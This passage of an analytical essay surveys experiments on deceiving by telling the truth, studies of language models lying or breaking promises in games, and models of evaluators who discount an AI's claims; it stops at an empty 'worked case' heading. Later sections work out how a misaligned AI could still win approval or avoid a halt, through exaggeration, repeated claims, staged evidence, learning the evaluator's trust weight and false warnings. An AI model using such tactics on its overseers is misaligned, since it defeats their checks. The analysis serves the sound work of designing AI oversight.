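| Individuals who lied | 44% | 35% | 59% |
| Individuals who told the truth, expecting belief | 31% | 36% | 9% |
| Individuals who told the truth, expecting disbelief | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| Receivers who followed the message | 67% | 75% | 74% |
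| Teams that lied | 23% | 23% | 25% |
| Teams that told the truth, expecting belief | 32% | 27% | 8% |
| Teams that told the truth, expecting disbelief | 45% | 50% | 67% |
| Receiver teams that followed the message | 64% | 45% | 67% |

Between a quarter and a third of individual senders told the truth while expecting the receiver to choose the wrong option. When the sender stood to gain €10, nearly four in five truthful messages came from senders who expected this.

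Some of these senders might have expected disbelief without wanting it, and told the truth because they refused to lie on principle. To check this, Sutter ran the team version and filmed the sender teams as they talked. Thirty-seven teams told the truth and expected the receivers to pick B. In 34 of them, the members said explicitly that the true message would earn them more because the receivers would take it to mean the opposite. The other three teams just didn't want to lie.

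Some teams also considered that the receivers might foresee the trick and follow the message after all. A lie would then be better, unless the receivers foresaw that too. Every team that reasoned this way ended up sending the truth. The teams look more honest than the individuals because they sent fewer false messages, but they more often told the truth in order to be disbelieved. Sutter connects this with other experiments in which teams reason more steps ahead than individuals do.

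### A forecast that was usually wrong

Most of these attempts to deceive with the truth failed, because individual receivers followed the message 72% of the time. With two options, a true message deceives better than a lie only if fewer than half of receivers follow the message. In the third treatment, 74% followed it, so a lie earned the sender about €12.40 on average and the truth about €7.60, assuming that receivers trusted true and false messages equally.

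As a group, the senders forecast this well, since about 70% of them expected the receiver to follow the message. Those who told the truth in order to be disbelieved wrongly expected only about a third of receivers to follow. The one exception was the team version in the second treatment, where only 45% of receiver teams followed the message. Telling the truth was therefore a slightly better way to deceive them, but that treatment had only 22 pairs of teams.

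The sender avoids this guesswork if the receiver predictably does the opposite of what the sender says. In the third treatment, a sender who knew the receiver would do this could tell the truth and collect €15 every time, more than lying earned against Sutter's mostly trusting receivers.

The same data show how a contrarian would have done against senders who did not expect one. It would have picked the better option whenever the sender lied, so against individuals it would have been right 44%, 35% and 59% of the time. Only the last is better than chance. Against the teams it would have been right about a quarter of the time, and a believer about three quarters, even though most of the teams' true messages were attempts to deceive.

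Only 2% or 3% of individuals sent the false message expecting the receiver to disbelieve it and end up with the better option. An aligned AI would have to lie in this way to be of any use to a contrarian.

### Reversers and pessimists

In *Who's the deceiver?*, Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini (2024) looked for a way to tell reversers from pessimists without filming them. Their 593 online senders played Gneezy's game and a second version in which the sender's message determined the payments and the receiver made no choice. Senders in the second version therefore didn't have to predict how the receiver would respond. They could earn more only by lying, so those who told the truth gave up money to be honest or kind.

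By Sutter's criterion, 68 of the senders (11.5%) were reversers. But 27 of the 68 also told the truth in the second game, which suggests they were honest people who didn't expect to be trusted. That leaves 41 reversers, or 7% of all senders.

Another 56 senders told the truth in the first game, said they expected the receiver to follow it, and then lied in the second game. The researchers suspect that most of these were reversers who hid their motive from the experimenters. This is less certain, because a sender with no idea how the receiver would react might tell the truth in the first game and then lie for the money in the second, once the outcome was sure. The researchers found no sign that uncertainty drove these choices, but say they cannot fully rule it out. If all 56 were reversers, the share rises to 16%.

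Both figures are well below Sutter's. The receivers were also more trusting, with 87% choosing the option the message recommended, and more of the senders expected this. It makes sense that fewer people would attempt a reversal when trust is higher, but the experiments also differ in other ways. The later one took place online in the United States, and the largest gain from deceiving was 50 pence.

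Of the 69 senders who had apparently lied to help a distrustful receiver, 51 lied again in the second game, where lying could not help anyone. Only the other 18, or 3% of the sample, look like genuine helpers.

### Ten options instead of two

Experimenters who want to study lying alone can add options to make it unattractive to tell the truth in order to be disbelieved. Suppose only one of n options pays the sender well, and the sender thinks the receiver will follow the message with probability p and otherwise pick at random among the rest. A lie that names the sender's favourite succeeds with probability p. The truth succeeds only if the receiver rejects it and then happens to pick the favourite, which has probability (1 − p)/(n − 1). *Dishonesty under scrutiny* (van de Ven and Villeval, 2015) shows that lying is therefore better whenever p is above 1/n, which is 50% with two options and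 10% with ten.

The researchers tried both versions with students in Lyon, adding an observer who could see who the sender was. The share of senders who lied rose from 47% with two options to 84% with ten. Senders' forecasts can't explain the whole increase, because the lying rate also rose, from 65% to 83%, among senders whose own forecasts made lying the profitable choice. The researchers suggest that senders may have resented a game in which nine of the ten options paid them less than the receiver.

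In another two-option treatment, the sender could chat with an observer who also gained from deceiving the receiver. In 19 of 29 chats, the two discussed the possibility that the receiver might not believe the message. One pair decided to tell the truth because it would leave them with a clear conscience and probably get them the money too. Telling the truth in order to be disbelieved can therefore appeal to people who would rather not lie.

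Even with more options, telling the truth is still the sender's best choice if the receiver never follows the message, because the probability of following it is zero, which is below any threshold. The receiver will seldom choose the sender's favourite option, though. Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues also cite an experiment by Christoph Vanberg in which some participants still tried to deceive by telling the truth after the experimenter added more possible messages.

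### Truth as the more persuasive message

Many people instead tell the truth because they expect it to convince. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, had 100 students each record two short videos, one about a real news story and one about an invented one. A student earned $10 if a receiver believed the video. On average the students expected receivers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones. Receivers actually believed 56% and 52%.

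Another 276 students chose whether to record a true or a false video. When a false video paid double, but only if the receiver believed it, 67% still recorded a true one. When a false video paid double whether or not anyone believed it, only 19% did. The researchers conclude that people stay honest because they believe the truth is persuasive. That is probably not the whole explanation, because a 51% chance of double pay is worth more than a 67% chance of single pay. But the finding usefully balances Sutter's, since some senders expect too little trust while others overrate how convincing the truth is. Both groups end up telling the truth when a lie would have paid them more.

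### Language models facing someone who expects a trick

*Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) reports an early experiment that gave ten language models short stories and asked what they would do. In one story, a burglar looking for an expensive item asks the model which of two rooms it is in. GPT-4 named the wrong room 98% of the time. In a harder version, a friend has told the model that the burglar knows the model plans to name the wrong room. The burglar is now close to a contrarian, so naming the right room would protect the item, but GPT-4 did this only 11.67% of the time and ChatGPT 5.83%.

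The models failed even though they could usually predict the burglar. GPT-4 answered correctly 95% of the time when asked separately where a forewarned person would look after the model had pointed to the wrong room, but it rarely chose its own message accordingly. Hagendorff observed that the models often lost track of which item was in which room. When prompted to think step by step about everyone's intentions and beliefs, GPT-4 successfully reversed its message 70% of the time, up from 11.67%, while ChatGPT did not improve.

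Today's models are far more capable than those of July 2023 used here, so the low scores are only of historical interest. The effect of step-by-step reasoning matters more, because many current models reason at length before they answer. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still cites the experiment as evidence that language models can deceive. It says the cause of GPT-4's advantage over older models is unclear and could be size, memorised text or the training method.

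A program can also profit from disbelief without using language. In the board game Stratego, players cannot see the ranks of each other's pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a position in which the program DeepNash moved its strongest piece, a 10, as openly as a bluffer would move a weak one. The opponent took the move for a bluff, attacked with an 8 and lost the 8. This single example does not establish how often DeepNash won pieces this way.

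### Persuasion between current models

In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) ran a tournament in which five language models played both sender and receiver. The sender sees 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and writes a message meant mostly to make the case look good. The receiver can pay to check a few of the claims and then has to estimate every fact. Each pair of models played 90 rounds with 12 facts and 90 with 24.

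The researchers weighted the facts by importance, with the weights adding up to 1. *Fabrication* measures how far the sender's claims about checkable facts depart from the truth, and *omission* is the weight of the facts it leaves out. *Paranoia* is the weight of the true claims that the receiver rejects. These are the results with 12 facts:

| Model | Fabrication as sender | Omission as sender | All claims rejected as receiver | True claims rejected (paranoia) | Average payoff as receiver |
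|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.05 | −0.20 |

About two fifths of the claims GPT-5-mini rejected were true, the highest proportion of the five models. Yet it earned the most as a receiver and also did best against its worst opponent. GPT-4.1-mini wrongly rejected the least but finished last, largely because it spent so much on checking. Unlike a contrarian, which rejects every true claim, a receiver that judged each claim separately could evidently reject some true claims and still do well.

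Mahmud and colleagues also varied how much the receiver could check the sender's claims, using only one pair of models, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. When they removed all checks and made claims free, which turned the game into cheap talk, fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply. The receiver became more paranoid and its estimates were least accurate. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, fabrication nearly disappeared and the sender left out unfavourable facts instead.

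Cheap talk therefore produced the widespread disbelief that reversal depends on. Whether Grok ever exploited this disbelief is unknown, because the measures count any true claim as honest, regardless of the sender's intent.

The benchmark by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, in which models announced the true state plus their own bias, tested larger and newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Models sent almost the same messages whether they were told to maximise their own payoff or to be honest. The reasoning models probably did not misunderstand the task, since they correctly identified both sides' ideal actions in 91% of test questions.

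But reversing its reports could not have helped a model in that benchmark, because the simulated receiver learned from data what each message meant. If a model had always reported 1 minus the true share, the receiver would have learned to subtract the report from 1. A contrarian with a fixed rule does not adapt in this way, so a sender could exploit it by reversing its reports.

No model in either of these 2026 experiments was told that its evaluator would disbelieve or reverse what it said. Several models in the tournament were small, fast versions, and the strongest public models of late 2026 are newer than any that were tested.

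### Ability and disposition

A model is very likely able to reverse its message, but it may not be disposed to. Once it knows that "unsafe" wins approval, it only has to swap two words. That is much easier than stating the intervals of a Crawford–Sobel equilibrium, which the reasoning models in the benchmark could do when prompted.

Evidence about models' disposition to deceive comes mostly from studies of false statements. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models play simple two-player games in which the model chose an action and then sent the other player a message. Nobody told the models to deceive. All of them misstated their action in at least some conditions, generally more often when it could benefit them. Models that reasoned better tended to misstate their actions more often. Most of these models, such as GPT-4 Turbo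 and the Claude 3 family, are now several generations old.

Newer models also make false statements without being told to. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested nine, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in games where a model publicly announces an action and then chooses one. It reports that the models readily broke their word out of self-interest, and it scores the written reasoning behind 20,428 such cases for signs that the model recognised what it was doing. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) had models pick a secret object in a game of Twenty Questions, then continued the same conversation in several parallel copies. A model that denied its chosen object in every copy had contradicted itself. Changing how the prompt framed the game was enough to produce this contradiction.

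These studies would count a model as honest if it told the truth because it expected to be disbelieved, the same problem Sutter found in Gneezy's count. Taylor and Bergen call a message deceptive if it misstates the facts in a way that would benefit the model when a credulous listener acts on it. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) also assumes a naive listener, who takes any stated fact to be true with high probability.

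The two-game method of Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues suggests a better test. Researchers could give a model a stake in the evaluator's decision and tell it either that the evaluator believes every message or that the evaluator believes the opposite of every message. An honest model would tell the truth in both conditions. A model that reverses strategically would lie to the believer and tell the truth to the contrarian, while one trying to help the evaluator would tell the truth to the believer and lie to the contrarian. To measure ability separately, the researchers could name the decision they want and ask the model for a message that would produce it.

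## Evaluators who give the AI's claims reduced weight

A less drastic way to distrust an AI is to move only part of the way towards what it says. An evaluator follows a *discounting rule* if the belief it acts on is

(1 − w) × prior + w × Bayesian posterior,

where the *trust weight* w is a fixed number between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the evaluator updates fully by Bayes' rule, and at w = 0 it ignores the AI. If the prior probability that a change is safe is 0.5 and the AI's message would justify 0.8, an evaluator with w = 0.5 acts as if the probability were 0.65. Unlike a contrarian, it never moves away from the evidence.

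Economists mostly study this rule as a mistake, which they call *conservatism* or *linear underreaction*. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026) use it in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* to describe people who give advice too little weight because an algorithm produced it, a tendency known as *algorithm aversion*. The arithmetic is the same whether evaluators apply the weight w out of habit or as a deliberate policy.

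### Exaggeration undoes most of the discount

To apply the rule, an evaluator has to know what posterior a message justifies. With cheap talk, it may have only the AI's stated confidence to go on, and may discount that. Suppose the AI scores each change from 0 to 10 and the evaluator halves every score. An AI that wants an effective score of 3 sends a 6. It can get any effective score up to 5 this way, so the discount limits it only by ruling out effective scores above 5.

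In a yes-or-no decision, the ceiling on how far a claim can move the evaluator blocks either every approval or none. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 0.5 probability that a proposal is safe and approves at 2/3 or above. If the evaluator gives the AI's claims a weight of w = 0.5, a claim of certain safety raises the estimate to 0.75, so the AI can get any proposal approved. To prevent this, the evaluator has to lower w below 1/3, and then even an honest claim can't win approval.

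An AI that wants the same outcome as the evaluator may also exaggerate. *Framing Effects on Strategic Information Design under Receiver Distrust and Unknown State* (Brown and Nadendla, 2020) models a sender and a receiver who both want the option with the highest reward but hold different beliefs about the rewards. The receiver averages its own beliefs with those the sender claims to hold. The sender has no reason to misreport if the receiver trusts it fully or ignores it. When the receiver trusts the sender only partly, a truthful report may be too weak to change the receiver's choice, so the sender has a reason to overstate. For example, if an AI is 80% sure a change is safe and says so, the evaluator with w = 0.5 would move only to 65%, just short of approval. The AI would have to claim at least 83% to get the change approved.

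Discounting works better if the evaluator first interprets a message in light of how the AI behaves, then discounts it. Lee, Lim and Zhao (2023), in *Cheap talk with prior-biased inferences*, add such a receiver to Crawford and Sobel's model and find that total welfare can exceed the maximum possible without the discount. They attribute this to the discount weakening the link between message and response without changing the messages' content.

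In the earlier release example, with a bias of 0.1 and a fully Bayesian evaluator, the AI could sustain only two intervals, and the evaluator's average squared error was 0.031. If the evaluator instead moves only 80% of the way from 0.5 towards the middle of the reported interval, three intervals become possible, with cut points at 0.125 and 0.375, and the evaluator releases to 15%, 30% or 65% of users. Its average squared error falls to 0.024, even though it responds to each report slightly wrongly. The AI's average loss also falls, from 0.041 to 0.034.

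### Persuading an evaluator who discounts

When the AI's reporting policy is fixed and known, the evaluator knows how much evidence each message provides. The AI therefore cannot offset the reduced weight by exaggerating and has to supply stronger evidence.

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) gives the standard method for finding the AI's best policy. It covers every updating rule under which the evaluator's final belief depends only on the prior and the correct posterior. For each correct posterior, one calculates the belief the evaluator will hold, the decision it will then make, and the AI's payoff from that decision, then graphs the payoff against the correct posterior. The AI can produce any spread of correct posteriors that averages to the prior, so it can reach any point at the prior on a straight line between two points of the graph. Its best payoff is the height,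 at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the graph. Kamenica and Gentzkow used the same construction for Bayesian receivers, and discounting the AI's claims changes only the graph.

Pan and colleagues illustrate the discounting rule with a prior of 0.25, an approval threshold of 0.60 and w = 0.7. The evaluator approves if 0.25 × (1 − w) + w × posterior is at least 0.60, which means that the correct posterior must be at least

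0.25 + 0.35/w.

The cutoff is 0.60 at w = 1 and 0.75 at w = 0.7. Like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, the AI does best by calling every safe change "safe", along with as many unsafe ones as the cutoff allows. The share of changes approved is the prior divided by the cutoff, so it falls from 5/12 to 1/3.

To calculate the evaluator's payoff, suppose it gains 0.4 from approving a safe change and loses 0.6 from approving an unsafe one. The right approval threshold is then a 0.60 probability that the change is safe. The table covers 1,200 changes, 300 of them safe.

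| Trust weight w | Posterior the AI must supply | Safe changes approved | Unsafe changes approved | Evaluator's payoff per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 300 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 300 | 16 | 0.09 |
| 0.467 | 1 | 300 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Below 0.467 | None is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fully trusting evaluator gains nothing from the AI's information, because whenever it approves a change, the AI has left it exactly indifferent between approving and rejecting. An evaluator who discounts the AI's claims forces the AI to give better evidence. At a weight of w = 0.467, the AI has to reveal the truth about every change, and the evaluator does as well as if it had known the truth itself. If w is any lower, the evaluator rejects even changes that are proven safe, and its payoff drops to zero.

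The best trust weight is therefore very close to one of the worst. An evaluator who set w to 0.467 and underestimated the prior as 0.24 instead of 0.25 would reject everything. Choosing 0.5 gives up less than a tenth of the possible gain and leaves some room for error.

The drop is less sudden when quality varies by degrees. De Clippel and Zhang consider a firm that decides what to reveal about a product to a customer. Suppose the product's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the customer's alternative is worth 0.7. The firm's best policy is to recommend the product whenever its value is above some cutoff. A Bayesian customer faces a cutoff of 0.4, buys many products worth less than the alternative, and on average gains nothing. With w = 0.8, the cutoff rises to 0.5 and the average gain is 0.025. The gain peaks at 0.045 when w is about 0.57 and the cutoff is exactly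 0.7. It is 0.04 at w = 0.5 and falls to zero at w = 0.4.

### What persuasion is worth without a discount

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, calculate how much an evaluator who fully trusts a persuader can gain when it makes several related decisions at once. In their model, the state is a string of n yes-or-no facts. The evaluator earns 1 for each fact it guesses correctly, and the AI earns 1 for each "yes" the evaluator guesses, whatever the truth. The AI commits to the messaging policy that is best for itself.

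If the evaluator would get R₀ of n facts right on average from the prior alone, the AI's optimal policy can raise this to at most (n + R₀)/2. With ten facts and a prior score of 6, the limit is 8. Guessing from the prior gets at least half the facts right on average, so persuasion can't improve the evaluator's score by more than 50%.

The proof relies on a cap on the sum of the AI's and the evaluator's scores. Each can earn up to 1 on a true fact, but they can earn only 1 between them on a false one, because a "yes" is then wrong. Anything that guarantees the AI a high score therefore limits the evaluator's. The AI can guarantee itself a good score by drawing a second string at random from the prior and showing the evaluator both strings without saying which is real. The evaluator then considers each equally likely, and is willing to guess "yes" wherever either string has a "yes".

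When the facts are independent, the evaluator gains nothing, because the AI can manipulate its belief about each fact separately. Correlations make this harder, since a message about one fact also reveals something about the others. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-fact example in which the evaluator's score rises by a factor of 39/31, or about 26%. The software changes in the table are unrelated yes-or-no decisions, so a trusting evaluator gains nothing there.

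### When the discount helps and when it doesn't

Pan and colleagues prove that, whatever reporting policy the AI commits to, an evaluator who follows the discounting rule does at least as well on average as one with no information. If discounted evidence is enough to make the evaluator change its decision, the full evidence favours the change even more strongly. The evaluator may therefore fail to change its decision when it should, but it never changes it when the evidence favours keeping it. The proof assumes that the evaluator knows the AI's actual reporting policy, so it doesn't cover an evaluator who discounts bare claims without knowing that policy.

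Discounting the AI's claims more heavily doesn't always help the evaluator. In another of their examples, the evaluator can do nothing, take a modest step or take a drastic one, and the AI prefers the drastic step. At w = 1 the AI persuades the evaluator to take the drastic step, and the evaluator's average payoff is 0.3. At w = 1/3 no evidence can persuade the evaluator to take it, so the AI settles for the modest step and the payoff falls to 0.25. At w = 0.2 the evaluator needs much better evidence to take even the modest step, and the payoff rises to 0.33.

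De Clippel and Zhang's 2020 working paper shows that an AI that wants the same decision whatever the facts are always does at least as well with a less sceptical evaluator. An AI whose preferences depend on the facts may prefer some scepticism. In the paper's example, Abe gathers information for a manager, who will assign a project to Abe, assign it to Bob or drop it. The project is initially equally likely to be good or bad. Abe gains 1 from running a good project and loses 2 from running a bad one, but the manager gives the project to Bob if the chance that it is good exceeds 80%, so Abe has to keep his reports vague enough to avoid making the manager too confident. If the manager discounts the reports slightly, with w = 0.9, the true probability can reach 83% before Bob gets the project. Abe's average payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.30 because he reports more accurately and takes on fewer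 bad projects.

### The cost with an honest AI

The gains in the table come from an AI that responds to distrust by supplying better evidence, but an honest AI may have no better evidence to give. Suppose such an AI correctly reports a probability of 0.7 that a change is safe. The evaluator should approve the change, since the threshold is 0.60. At w = 0.7, however, the evaluator acts on a probability of 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.565 and wrongly rejects the change.

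Suppose the honest AI gives this report for 400 of the 1,200 changes and reports 0.025 for the other 800. An evaluator with w = 1 approves the 400, of which 280 are safe, and earns 0.033 per change. An evaluator with w below 0.78 approves none and earns nothing. At 0.467, the trust weight that works best against the persuader, an honest AI can win approval only for changes it is certain are safe.

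If an evaluator has to use one trust weight for many AIs, the best weight depends on the share of them that are persuaders. Lowering w from 1 to 0.7 gains 0.05 per change with a persuader and loses 0.033 per change with the honest AI just described. In this example, discounting therefore helps on average only if more than 40% of the AIs are persuaders.

A single trust weight also suits some kinds of decisions better than others. In a yes-or-no decision, discounting amounts to requiring more evidence for approval, but how much more depends on the prior. With w = 0.467 and a threshold of 0.60, the evaluator demands certainty when the prior is 0.25, but only a posterior of 0.83 when the prior is 0.4. When the prior is 0.1, it rejects even changes that the AI has proved safe.

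### Underweighted warnings

Discounting the AI's claims keeps the evaluator's beliefs closer to the prior, which helps any AI that prefers what the evaluator would do without information. Suppose the evaluator must decide whether to halt a running system. The prior probability of a serious fault is 0.25, and the evaluator halts the system if its estimate reaches 0.60. The AI wants the system to keep running. If the AI can stay silent, it does, and the system keeps running no matter how much weight the evaluator gives the AI's claims.

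Suppose the AI must run a test and report the results truthfully. In 400 of 1,200 cases, the test raises the probability of a fault to 0.7, and these 400 cases include 280 of the 300 real faults. A fully trusting evaluator halts the system in all 400. An evaluator with w = 0.7 acts on a probability of 0.565 in those cases and never halts the system, so it runs in all 300 cases with a real fault. The AI gets the outcome it wanted while obeying the disclosure rule, without having to design the test or distort the results.

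An approval-seeking AI is in the same position when the evaluator already leans towards approval. With a prior of 0.7 and w = 0.467, evidence that lowers the true probability of safety to 0.5 leaves the evaluator at 0.61. Its distrust, which was supposed to make it more careful, therefore leads it to approve a change that it should reject.

### Evidence in instalments

A Bayesian ends up with the same belief whether evidence arrives all at once or in pieces, but an evaluator who discounts each piece separately does not. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2026) proves that in some settings a sender facing this kind of evaluator does strictly better by delivering its evidence in two steps. Azrieli and Das gave examples of this in 2025.

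With the same prior of 0.25 and threshold of 0.60, and w = 0.4, a single conclusive test of a safe change moves the evaluator to 0.55, which is not enough for approval. If the AI then runs a second conclusive test, the evaluator moves 40% of the remaining distance to 1, reaching 0.73, and approves the change, although a Bayesian would have learned nothing from the second test.

Here both sides benefit, because the extra step lets the evaluator act on good evidence. At w = 0.7, where one step is already enough, the extra step helps the AI but harms the evaluator. The AI can get about 108 unsafe changes approved instead of 100 by splitting its evidence between two imperfect tests.

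Spreading persuasion over several messages is more dangerous when the evaluator discounts bare claims but treats every repetition as new evidence. With a trust weight of w = 0.2, the claim that a change is certainly safe raises the evaluator's probability that it is safe from 0.25 to 0.40 the first time, to 0.52 the second and to 0.616 the third, which is enough for approval. The AI can win approval this way at any trust weight above zero if it can repeat the claim often enough. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to apply the discount to the conversation as a whole.

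### Keeping the trust weight secret

So far we have assumed that the AI knows w. If it didn't, it might have to give better evidence to be safe. *Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (Kosterina, 2022) studies a closely related problem in which the sender doesn't know the receiver's prior. The sender knows only that the receiver assigns each state at least a certain minimum probability, and it chooses the policy that does best against the least favourable prior within those limits.

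Kosterina proves that the receiver strictly prefers a sender who is ignorant in this way to one who knows the prior exactly. Complete ignorance is best for the receiver, because the sender becomes so cautious that it recommends action only when a fully informed receiver would agree. She suggests that courts might therefore delay telling prosecutors which judge will hear a case.

However, a partial increase in ignorance can hurt both sides. A more ignorant sender recommends action less often in each state where the receiver would object, which helps the receiver. But it may also start recommending action in bad states where it previously never did, and this can outweigh the benefit. In the courtroom, the prosecutor may win fewer convictions of people who are probably innocent but start winning some against people who are completely innocent.

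The same reasoning applies to a hidden trust weight. Suppose a cautious AI knows only that the evaluator's trust weight w is between 0.467 and 1, and wants to be sure of persuading the evaluator. It has to reveal the truth about every change, and the evaluator earns 0.10 whatever its real trust weight. The evaluator then does best to trust the AI fully while the AI can't rule out a lower weight, because a fully trusting evaluator can also make full use of an honest AI's uncertain reports.

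An AI that is willing to gamble is harder to deter. De Clippel and Zhang's method also covers a sender who assigns probabilities to different updating rules, by averaging the payoff graphs. Suppose the AI thinks that w is either 1 or 0.467. Full disclosure wins approval for 25% of changes whichever value is correct. Aiming at the trusting evaluator wins approval for 5/12 of them if w is 1 and none otherwise, so the AI prefers this gamble if it thinks the probability that w = 1 is above 60%. The evaluator then gains nothing, because a trusting evaluator is left indifferent between approving and rejecting, and a sceptical one rejects everything.

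### How quickly an AI can learn the trust weight

An evaluator's trust weight, w, is also hard to keep secret, because the evaluator's decisions reveal it. Pan and colleagues study an AI that makes the same kind of recommendation T times, sees each decision and adjusts its reporting policy. They measure the AI's *regret*, which is the total payoff it loses compared with an AI that knew w from the start.

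Repeatedly halving the range of possible values for w produces regret of order log T. The paper's algorithm does better because overestimating w is worse than underestimating it. An AI that underestimates w still gets approval, though it supplies more evidence than it needs, while one that overestimates w supplies too little and is not approved. It is therefore better to approach the true value from below.

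In the running example, the AI knows at the start that w is between 0.467 and 1, since otherwise persuasion would be impossible. Suppose the true value is 0.7. The AI begins with a step of 1/2 and tries a policy that would just persuade an evaluator with w = 0.967, which the evaluator refuses. It squares the step to 1/4 and tries 0.717, which also fails. With a step of 1/16, it succeeds at 0.529, 0.592 and 0.654, and now knows that w is between 0.654 and 0.717. The next step is 1/256. Each round leads to at most one refusal, and the range shrinks so fast that six rounds are enough for either a million or a billion decisions.

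The regret is of order log log T, and Pan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a lower order. In practice, an evaluator who makes many similar decisions with a fixed trust weight should therefore assume that a capable AI knows the weight. In the example, the evaluator's payoff settles at 0.05, the same as if w had been public.

The theorem assumes that w never changes and that the evaluator answers each message without thinking about what its answer reveals. An evaluator who sometimes refused adequate evidence to seem more sceptical would break the second assumption, but would also reject some good changes.

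The evaluator may not want to keep w secret from the AI. In the example with the modest and drastic steps, an AI that wrongly assumes w = 1 fails to persuade an evaluator with w = 0.2. That evaluator earns 0, but would earn 0.33 if the AI knew w. With w = 1/3, the same mistake helps the evaluator, which earns 0.30 instead of 0.25.

### Letting the message change the trust

A fixed trust weight discounts every message equally. Someone unsure whether to trust a source would discount some messages more than others, because some messages are themselves grounds for suspicion. *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a text message that appears to come from a sibling and asks for money. The message is more believable if the sibling texts all the time than if they nearly always phone, because in the second case a scam is the more likely explanation.

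In their model, the evaluator assigns probability τ to the source behaving as described and 1 − τ to an alternative source. After each message, it uses Bayes' rule to update both its belief about the state and its trust in the source. Trust rises if the described source was more likely than the alternative to send that message, and falls if it was less likely. If the alternative source is pure noise, the resulting belief has the same form as the discounting rule, with the updated trust in place of w. In that case, the evaluator discounts rare messages more heavily than common ones, even when both would be equally strong evidence from a sound source. De Clippel and Zhang's method rules out this dependence on rarity.

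Noor and Yang cite two experiments from 2026 that are consistent with people giving claims reduced weight, though both concern information in general, not advice from AI. Saeed found that people updated less on average when a signal was rarer, even though it was equally strong evidence. In Hu's experiment, 95% of participants acted as if they were not fully confident in the information they were given.

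In one of Noor and Yang's examples, a strategic sender poses as a truthful one, and the same can happen when an AI labels software changes. Suppose the evaluator is 70% sure that the AI labels every change correctly, and otherwise expects it to call every change "safe". The prior is 0.25. The table compares this evaluator with one who treats each label as if it came from a truthful AI and then discounts it with w = 0.7.

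| AI's message | Belief with a fixed discount | Belief with Bayesian distrust | Trust in the AI after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 0.775 | 0.526 | 0.37 |
| "Unsafe" | 0.075 | 0 | 1 |

With an approval threshold of 0.60, the fixed discounter approves every change the AI calls "safe", so an AI that always says "safe" gets every change approved. The Bayesian sceptic rejects these changes because a dishonest AI says "safe" four times as often as an honest one. If only 5% of changes were safe, the sceptic's trust in the AI after hearing "safe" would drop to 0.10.

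The Bayesian sceptic also believes warnings completely, because it assumes a dishonest AI would never give one. It therefore doesn't underweight true warnings, as the fixed discounter does. But this works only if the assumption is right. If the AI wants to block safe changes, it can call every one of them "unsafe", and each false warning will make this evaluator certain that the AI is honest.

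## How much trust a possibly misaligned AI deserves

The Bayesian sceptic at the end of the last section guessed how a dishonest AI would behave, and an AI that behaved differently could win the sceptic's complete trust. Dworczak and Smolin look for a rule that needs no such guess. Their evaluator chooses the rule with the highest worst-case payoff, which is q times the rule's payoff from truthful reports plus (1 − q) times its payoff from the most damaging reports.

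In this model, the AI reports a probability for each possible state, such as an 80% chance that a change is safe. A report is truthful if it matches what the AI actually believes, even if that belief is wrong because the AI's information is incomplete. The evaluator may also have evidence that the AI cannot see.

### Face value, up to a limit

Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule amounts to choosing a *trust region*, a connected set of beliefs. If the AI reports a belief inside the region, the evaluator accepts it and combines it with its own evidence by Bayes' rule. If the report lies outside, the evaluator uses the nearest belief inside the region instead. The evaluator trusts the AI fully when the region contains every belief and ignores it when the region contains only the prior.

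"Nearest" refers to the cost of acting on the wrong belief. Let U(s) be the best average payoff available to the evaluator when s is the correct belief. The *Bregman distance* from s to another belief s′ is

D(s, s′) = U(s) − (average payoff, when s is correct, from the decision that is best for s′).

If the evaluator's loss is the squared error of its estimate, this is (s − s′)². In general it depends on the direction of the error. With the unequal stakes used earlier, approving a safe change earns 1, approving an unsafe one loses 2 and rejecting earns 0. An evaluator that treats a 0.5 probability of safety as certainty approves when it should reject, and loses 0.5 on average. An evaluator that treats certainty as 0.5 rejects when it should approve, and misses a gain of 1. A misaligned AI reports whichever belief in the region is farthest from its own by this measure.

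The first step of the proof is to discard every decision that isn't best under any belief. For each of these, some other decision, possibly a randomized one, does better in every state, so the evaluator can switch to it whatever the AI does. Next, since relabelling the messages doesn't change the damage a misaligned AI can do, the evaluator can match messages to decisions purely for the benefit of the truthful AI, responding to each report with the best decision for it, or with the closest substitute if the best one isn't reachable.

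The last step fills any gaps in the region. If two decisions are reachable, a misaligned AI can already produce any random mixture of them by choosing randomly between messages. The evaluator therefore risks nothing by adding a decision that does at least as well as some such mixture in every state. With these decisions added, the region is an interval of probabilities when the state is a yes-or-no fact.

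### A worked case

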